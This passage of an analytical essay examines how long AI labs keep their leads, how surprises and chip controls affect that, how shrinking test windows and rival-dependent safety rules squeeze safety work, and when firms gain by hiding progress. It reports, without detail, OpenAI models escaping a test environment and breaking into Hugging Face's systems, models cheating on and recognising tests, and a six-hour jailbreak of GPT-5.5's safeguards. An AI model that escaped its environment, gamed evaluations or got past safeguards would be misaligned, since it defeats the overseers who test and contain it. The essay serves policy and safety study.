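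The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 were even more confusing. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it outranked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on the hard maths problems of FrontierMath. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

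Most published lags also measure the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A lead, as defined here, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the leader and the follower improve at the same steady rate. scaling01, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. But by the same writer's trend lines, Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

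The difference is largest just after a surprise breakthrough, when the leader has jumped ahead of the trend but the backward-looking figure has not changed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the gap it reports, four to seven months, does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Release dates can also mislead by understating the leader's technical lead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If a leader tests a finished model for seven months and a follower releases its own immediately, the lag between releases is seven months shorter than the technical lead.

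### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement said OpenAI had trained the model to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Charts showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. Competitors therefore learned roughly what the approach was, that it worked, and that more computation would probably improve it.

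OpenAI kept most of its method secret, including its training data, how it rewarded the model, and whether o1 searched through many possible solutions before answering. Users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version. DeepSeek could in principle have trained on o1's final answers, but not on the full reasoning behind them.

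DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes what the company had to find out for itself. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search method like those in game-playing programs, but neither worked well enough. It succeeded with a simpler approach, rewarding its language model V3 mainly for correct final answers to problems that a computer could check, such as those in maths and programming. This raised the model's score on a maths contest from 15.6% to 71%. The resulting model's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

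DeepSeek had done some of the work before September. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used, in a paper on mathematical reasoning that February. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation while they answer. DeepSeek also had a strong language model to build on. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

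How long DeepSeek took to catch up depends on which models one compares:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1 preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Full o1, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 | 258 |

The 130 days between the first o1 and R1 best measure how long DeepSeek took to release a similar product, but the 258 days from the first o1 to R1's May update may better measure how long it took to match o1's ability. R1 did about as well as the full o1 on the tests in DeepSeek's paper, but Cloutier and colleagues found it 12 points behind on their own selection of tests, and only the May update closed that gap. By then OpenAI had released o3, which was about five points ahead of the updated R1 on Epoch AI's index.

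### Does surprise lengthen a lead?

Followers should catch up faster if they expected the breakthrough, because they can start work before its release. Suppose that matching an advance takes eight months, five for research and three for training, and that seeing the leader's result saves two months of research. A follower that starts on the day of the release needs six months. One that expected the advance and started research five months earlier needs only the three months of training.

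However, a developer that expects the advance saves those three months only if it has already started the work. OpenAI's surprising Olympiad result gave it almost no lead because Google had done similar work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, arrived about two weeks after Anthropic announced that model. This was possible only because OpenAI had already been building GPT-5.5.

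The companies that DeepSeek inspired were followers without a parallel project. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that some Chinese laboratories "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek". Many Chinese companies took about six months to get close to the best open-weight models. That is much longer than two weeks, but these companies could download R1 and read how DeepSeek had made it. A company starting from nothing after a secret breakthrough would probably need longer.

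GPT-4 is the strongest evidence against a simple link between surprise and long leads. Rivals had expected it for months, yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it led the company's index for about a year. No model since has led for as long, and o1 is second at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks.

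But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the summer before its release, so rivals were probably too far behind by then for a few months' warning to help much. Catching up has also become faster since then for reasons unrelated to surprise, as more companies now have the staff, chips and methods to follow quickly. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight developers needed 8.5 months to match the first major reasoning model, but only 4.8 to 6 months to match the models that began the current period of AI agents. They chose the models and benchmarks themselves, so the exact figures are debatable.

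Surprise therefore seems to lengthen a lead mainly when rivals have no similar project. Anticipated advances often have short leads because several companies are usually already building them, and those companies would finish close together even if none had forecast the others' progress. If a surprise convinces doubters that a goal is feasible, their extra effort can then shorten the lead.

### Chip controls and limits on distillation in 2026

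A company can expect an advance, know roughly how to achieve it and still lack the computing power. In the example above, a follower with half as many chips would need six months for training instead of three. It would then be nine months behind if the release surprised it and six if it had started early. The shortage adds three months in both cases, and would add more if the research also needed many chips.

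In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures have delayed important releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

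Less frequent releases increase a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the leaders as before. Suppose a company is four months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese companies' releases could partly offset this, unless the same rules delay them too.

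Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. That would be only two months longer than the average since 2023 and well below the maximum of 14. At the end of November, the rule was too new for benchmark results to show its effect. The limits on distillation tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused any change.

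Limits on distillation may also be easier to get around than limits on computing power. Followers can keep the outputs they have already collected, and DeepSeek's smaller models needed only 4 billion tokens, which a developer could spread over many accounts. Lost computing power is harder to replace, because a follower needs it to test ideas and train models whether or not it uses distillation.

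## What happens to the time available for safety work?

A company that expects a rival to catch up in three months can spend up to three months testing a new model and still release it first. If the rival turns out to be closer, the company has to test less or let the rival release first.

Suppose a company has just finished a model that needs 60 days of testing and expects a rival to match it in 90 days, which leaves a safety margin of 30 days. Then the company learns that the rival needs only 30 days. If it insists on releasing first, it is now 30 days short of the testing time it needs.

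The company could still test for 60 days and release second, so the shortage comes partly from its wish to be first. Halving the testing time can also more than double the number of faults missed. Suppose each hidden fault has the same chance of being found on each day of testing, and 60 days would leave 5% of the faults undiscovered. Stopping after 30 days would leave about 22%, more than four times as many.

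Anticipation helps because much of the work doesn't require a finished model. While the model is still in training, the company can write tests, hire outside testers and build safeguards. Suppose this preparation makes up 35 of the 60 days:

| Situation when the model is finished | Rival needs 90 days | Rival needs 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation, 60 days of work left | 30 days spare | 30 days short |
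| Preparation already done, 25 days left | 65 days spare | 5 days spare |
| No preparation and an unexpected danger, 100 days left | 10 days short | 70 days short |

In the last row, testers discover a dangerous ability that nobody had planned for, and dealing with it takes another 40 days. The company then runs short of time even if its rival is slow. If it also loses 60 days because of the news about its rival, it ends up 70 days short.

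OpenAI and Google both plan for some of this work in their rules for dangerous models. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to reach a dangerous level of ability, even before formally deciding that the model has reached it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level to give the company some warning.

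But a company can prepare only for dangers it foresees. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. A developer can therefore build a model that is very good at hacking without intending to. Tests can also become too easy, as AISI found when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time at its longest self-contained hacking tasks.

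### How long do companies test their models?

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

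According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company published its current framework shortly after these reports. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and an internal safety group can also request "deep dives", such as testing by human experts or laboratory studies. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development.

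Outside testers were still complaining in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research non-profit METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

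The amount of work required is also growing. Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. Another testing company, EquiStamp, had received a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

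These reports suggest that testing windows have become shorter, but the figure for GPT-4 covers OpenAI's whole effort, while the later figures cover the time some testers were given. A developer may also test for much longer than it lets outsiders test. Releases have become more frequent too. A company that releases one model a year and tests it for six months does about as much testing as one that releases six models and tests each for a month. A month may be enough if each new model differs only slightly from the last, but a small update can also bring a large jump in ability.

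Testing more often can make the tests less thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had made teams concentrate on running tests often, at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods.

None of this evidence connects a shorter testing window with a particular surprise, and automation and frequent releases offer other explanations.

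Testing before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests. If so, a company that delays a release but keeps training gains less safety than the length of the delay would suggest.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow competitors' behaviour to affect how cautious they have to be. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI is not known to have announced such a change.

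Google can consider that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. It can also treat its security against theft as adequate if similar models have the same level of security.

Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on its lead over competitors. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could replace all its researchers and research engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

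Under this rule, a surprise can therefore shorten the time available for safety work. Suppose Anthropic is clearly ahead and needs 60 days to make its case for safety. On day 20 it learns that a competitor is only ten days away. Its promise to delay then lapses with 40 days of work left. Anthropic separately promises that if there is strong evidence that all close competitors have good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. No promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

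The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, went further than this. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI, a research organisation, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

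The main argument for these clauses is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

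The argument makes sense for misuse. Suppose criminals use an unprotected public model to carry out 100 serious attacks a year. A second unprotected model of the same ability might raise the total to only 105, because most of the criminals already have what they need. Safeguards on the second model would therefore prevent only five attacks a year.

But the same example shows how such reasoning can keep standards low. Once both models are unprotected, neither company can prevent more than a few attacks by fixing its own model, because the criminals would switch to the other. Each can truthfully say that its own safeguards would make little difference, although the two companies together could prevent all 105 attacks. Google similarly writes in its framework that some protections work only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

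The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each careless company adds to the total risk. If two companies each run a 2% risk that a model escapes their control, the chance of at least one escape is almost 4%, assuming the risks are independent. Google's framework partly reflects this. It lists rivals' public models among the factors Google considers when assessing safeguards against misuse, but not when assessing the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction and can apply to AI that speeds up AI research.

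Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom", but if that developer's standards are very low, OpenAI's could fall a long way and still meet this promise. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

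Conditional promises may also influence rivals less. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to move slowly, but a company that will speed up whenever a competitor gets close has made no such commitment. However, rivals may not believe an unconditional promise if keeping it would badly hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its own. In a LessWrong forum discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that he had always presented such commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed "escape clauses" too. On that view, the commitments were never mainly meant to make one company pause voluntarily.

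### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

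Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. According to its announcement, quoted by Willison, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In the meantime it gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners and promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

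The project depended on how long Anthropic's lead would last. Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models, which criminals could run themselves, caught up in finding flaws.

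The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, took much longer. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by the model's estimate, had found 6,202 serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

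A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design repairs. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. At the average pace of the first 45 days, maintainers would take about two years to repair all the remaining flaws. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, since many reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

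In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its account. Anthropic said that publishing details before a repair would help attackers. This is reasonable for individual flaws, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's own figures.

The lead helped companies that could repair their own code at once. It was less useful to projects with too few people, and a longer lead would have helped them only if somebody was available to do the work. Earlier warning might have helped more, because if large software companies had expected such a model in 2025, they could have hired and trained people to handle the reports before large numbers arrived. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 new organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*,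 2026).

### Did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's lead soon looked much shorter than the company had expected. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and AISI published a comparison of the two models on 30 April. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder notes was within the margin of error. Earlier that month, AISI had given Mythos Preview a score of 73%, more than four points higher. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

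By these results, a competitor had caught up in weeks instead of at least six months, which would make GPT-5.5 a surprise breakthrough for Anthropic.

In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the first comparisons used an early version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners had received a much stronger one. AISI had published results for a newer version in May, and the difference was clear:

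| Measure | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking tasks (AISI, April) | 68.6% | Not in this comparison | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, successful attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| Months ahead of the trend (Epoch AI) | Not given | About 7 | 2 to 3 |

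Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index to estimate how far each model was ahead of the trend. Based on its figures, OpenAI was about four months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic, after allowing for GPT-5.5's slightly later release. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's forecast still looks too long, but by much less than it did in April.

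Later in June, an updated version of GPT-5.5 made for security work scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. These scores don't prove that OpenAI had closed the gap, since Epoch AI considered CyberGym almost too easy to separate the best models.

Anthropic knew which version of the model it had given to its partners, but officials and security teams who relied on the April comparison could have wrongly concluded that the defenders' head start was almost over. If Anthropic had made such a mistake about its own lead, it might have cut its testing unnecessarily.

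Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on looking for flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some of the repairs might therefore have been possible before April if somebody had paid for them.

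A company can also match a competitor's ability without making it available to attackers. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and gave a less restricted version only to approved defenders. But AISI's testers developed a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, in six hours, and it worked on every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

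The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview, or might have done so because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. No disaster followed the release of GPT-5.5, which gives the suggestion some support, but GPT-5.5 is the weaker of the two models. Anthropic kept its restrictions after this unexpected success by a competitor. On 22 May, about a month later, it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely.

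### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

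OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then allowed work to resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards.

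A second discovery added to the work on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* already said that development of such a model should halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had published this rule 16 months earlier, before it knew how close its competitors would be. It paused only part of Astra's development and continued some training and testing under stricter security.

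OpenAI did this while it had less revenue than Anthropic. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had declined to pause, saying that it did not need to stop work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that always put being first above safety would have improved its security after the Hugging Face accident while continuing to train at full speed.

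OpenAI wrote that the new measures had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an automated system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. Part of the system reads the model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown is not always an accurate guide to what a model is doing.

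OpenAI probably had reasons for the pause besides concern for safety. It had just had a public accident and was preparing to sell shares. It had also lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Competition for staff may therefore have made OpenAI more cautious, despite the pressure to move quickly that came from competition for customers. Freedman also thought market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

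On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra within days. Soon afterwards its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports this alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

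OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and testing of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The incident came about a month after the first pause was announced, so two weeks had not been enough to make the research systems secure.

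During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. This would move some safety work from the weeks before a release to before training, when a company has more time and is under less pressure from a rival's launch.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half the median time a model has led Epoch AI's index, which is seven weeks. They covered different kinds of work, so they may have delayed OpenAI's releases by less than 25 days. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the pauses did not set it back much.

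Both times, OpenAI paused because its own models had done something unexpected. The surprises created more safety work, and the company took more time to do it rather than leave more of it undone. It is harder to know what the company would have done if a competitor had released a much stronger model in the same weeks. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that pausing had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

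## When does it pay an AI company to hide its progress?

A company that makes a breakthrough has a reason to keep quiet, because rivals that don't know about it will start catching up later, and the company will keep its lead for longer. It also has reasons to talk, because customers can't buy something they have never heard of, and investors can't put a value on it.

AI companies hide different things, and rivals can still learn something in most cases:

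| What the company keeps back | Example | What rivals still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the advance | A stronger model that only the company's staff know about | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| The method | OpenAI's o1, whose training and full reasoning OpenAI kept secret | That the goal is feasible, and what the result can do |
| Access | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in public but gave only to chosen organisations | That the goal is feasible, though they can't test the model or train on its answers |

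To keep rivals from learning that an advance is possible, a company has to hide that it made the advance. Hiding only the method makes rivals spend more on experiments, and withholding access to the model prevents them from distilling it, but neither hides that the advance is possible.

### Hiding a faster route

Secrecy can also help a firm by making its rival waste time, as Kim and Poggi (2025) show in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. In their model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. Each can develop the product with an old technology, or first do research to find a new one that makes development faster. Their example is the Covid-19 vaccines, for which AstraZeneca used an established technology while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which was not yet in practical use but was faster once it worked.

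Suppose a firm takes two years on average to finish with the old technology (a rate of 0.5 a year) and half a year with the new one (a rate of 2). Finding the new technology takes a year on average (a rate of 1). A firm that looks for the new technology first therefore finishes in a year and a half on average, compared with two years using the old one, so both firms start with research.

Then one firm finds the new technology, and its rival learns of it. If the rival goes back to the old technology, its chance of finishing first is 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%. If it continues its research, it must make the discovery before the first firm finishes, which has a one in three chance, and then win an even race, so its chance is only 17%. The rival therefore does better to give up the research, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy.

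Their general rule compares a rival's speed with a threshold:

threshold = discovery rate × new rate × (1/old rate − 1/discovery rate − 1/new rate)

In this example the threshold is 1 × 2 × (2 − 1 − 0.5) = 1, so a firm whose rival finishes at a rate of exactly 1 is indifferent between research and the old technology. A rival with the new technology finishes at a rate of 2, which is above the threshold, so the firm stops its research and uses the old technology. Firms behave this way whenever the threshold lies between the old rate and the new one. If discovery is so quick that the threshold is above the new rate, firms keep researching whatever their rivals have found.

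The firm that made the discovery can prevent this response by keeping the discovery secret. The rival then keeps looking for something its competitor already has, and the rival's chance of winning stays at 17% instead of rising to 20%.

A company can instead patent the discovery and sell its rival a licence. This choice depends partly on prior-use rights, which let a firm keep using a technology it discovered and kept secret, even if somebody else later patents it. Kim and Poggi's condition for complete secrecy requires the threshold to be above the discovery rate. The next table therefore uses a discovery rate of 1.2, which gives a threshold of 1.6. It assumes a prize of $100 million and costs of $1 million a year for each firm.

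| What the discoverer does | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Patents the technology and licenses it to the rival | $79.9m |
| Hides it, with a prior-use right that always holds | $80.8m |
| Hides it, with a prior-use right that holds half the time | $75.2m |

Strong prior-use rights make secrecy the better choice if the prize is large enough, because they reduce the risk that a firm that hides a discovery will have to pay its rival for the right to use it. In this example, the prize has to be more than $24.5 million even if the right always holds. Part of a licence's value comes from the costs saved by finishing sooner, and those savings matter less as the prize grows. Kim and Poggi conclude that very large rewards can slow innovation, because firms stop sharing what they find. The gain from secrecy is small, though, at about 1% of the firm's expected profit in the table.

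This model fits AI only in part. The prize is large, but AI companies rarely license training methods to direct competitors, and a company would find it hard to prove that a rival had privately used a patented one. Without a licence fee, a firm in this example would expect $79.6 million if it revealed its discovery, so secrecy would be better whatever the size of the prize.

The fall-back response is harder to find in AI. After OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek and other companies built their own reasoning models instead of returning to older methods. In the theoretical model, everyone already knows that the new technology exists and how hard it is to find, whereas rivals learned from o1 which route to take. An AI company may still gain by hiding a discovery, but mainly because its rivals would otherwise follow the same route.

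A related kind of secrecy, hiding failed research, may fit AI better. Akcigit and Liu (2015) found that a firm that has abandoned a dead end has a reason not to tell its rival, because the rival will then waste money on it. DeepSeek's paper on R1, however, described two approaches that had not worked.

### Improving a breakthrough in secret

A company may also stay silent because its advance is not ready. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models firms that improve a breakthrough in private, at the risk that a rival goes public first. The researchers in *Researcher's Dilemma* face the same risk. A firm in the patent model ends the race by patenting its innovation, and the patent reveals the technology to future competitors.

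Hopenhayn and Squintani found that firms can reveal innovations too early, because they fear that a rival will patent first. Economists had mostly worried that firms would keep innovations secret for too long. That can happen too, because a firm that hides a breakthrough ignores the money its rivals are spending to make the same discovery and what others could build on the innovation if they knew about it.

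To see which effect is larger in practice, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. Breeders revealed new seeds too early. The best research time for society was 43% longer than theirs, and their innovations were worth only 62% of what they could have been. With two competing firms instead of four, that share rose to 87%. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how fast a new seed gains value with further work, so they chose growth rates that matched the industry's returns and research times.

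A lab that keeps a finished model secret can use the extra time for safety tests. But the firms Hopenhayn and Squintani studied use that time only to make their product more valuable.

### When an announcement discourages a rival

A leading company might do better to announce a success if the news would discourage its rivals. Kocourek (2021) studies when this works in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*. In the model, two firms compete for a patent that takes two breakthroughs to win, and each firm chooses how hard to work at every moment. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how it did so, as Samsung did by publishing a video of a working folding phone.

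The effect depends on how far the rival has progressed. The table gives the rival's effort when both firms can see each other's progress, calculated from Kocourek's equations for firms that don't mind waiting for the prize.

| The rival's own progress | Its effort if you have no breakthrough | Its effort if you have one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 | −30% |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 | +76% |

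Kocourek based the model on Grossman and Shapiro's race. In both, a rival eases off when it learns that it is behind and works much harder when it learns that the race is level. If a firm cared only about its rival's average effort at that moment, these two effects would cancel out when the chance that the rival had already succeeded was 27%. If the chance were higher, the firm should stay silent.

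Kocourek finds two further reasons for silence when progress is private. The discouraged rival may make its own breakthrough later, and it will then speed up because it knows the race is close. It will also never reveal that breakthrough, so the firm that announced first can no longer tell whether it is ahead. A firm therefore announces at once only if breakthroughs take a long time and its rival has not announced one. If breakthroughs come quickly, neither firm announces. In intermediate cases, each firm would prefer the other to announce first.

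AI research looks easy in this sense, because followers often catch up within months and sometimes within weeks. The model therefore predicts that AI companies will keep quiet about their progress. By its logic, OpenAI had an especially strong reason to keep quiet about its Mathematical Olympiad result in July 2025, because Google had already reached the same standard and the news could only have encouraged it. OpenAI announced the result anyway, though it had no plans to release the AI system soon. Either it didn't know how close Google was, or it wanted to impress somebody other than Google.

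### Reasons to announce

An announcement can deter a rival even if it also helps the rival technically. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, working paper 2004, published 2008) models a leader with a half-finished project and a rival that doesn't know whether the leader will continue. The leader can show that it will by disclosing its results so far. The rival may then quit, but if it stays, it can use those results.

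For example, suppose that intermediate results range from 0 to 1 in quality and finishing the project costs 0.4. A firm that has to share the market earns 60% of what it would earn alone. By Gill's formula, a follower that expects the leader to continue should do so itself only if its own result is at least one third. A follower with a result of 0.1 will therefore quit, unless the leader's disclosure improves its position. Suppose the disclosure closes half the gap between them:

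- If the leader discloses a result of 0.5, the follower moves up to 0.3 and still quits.
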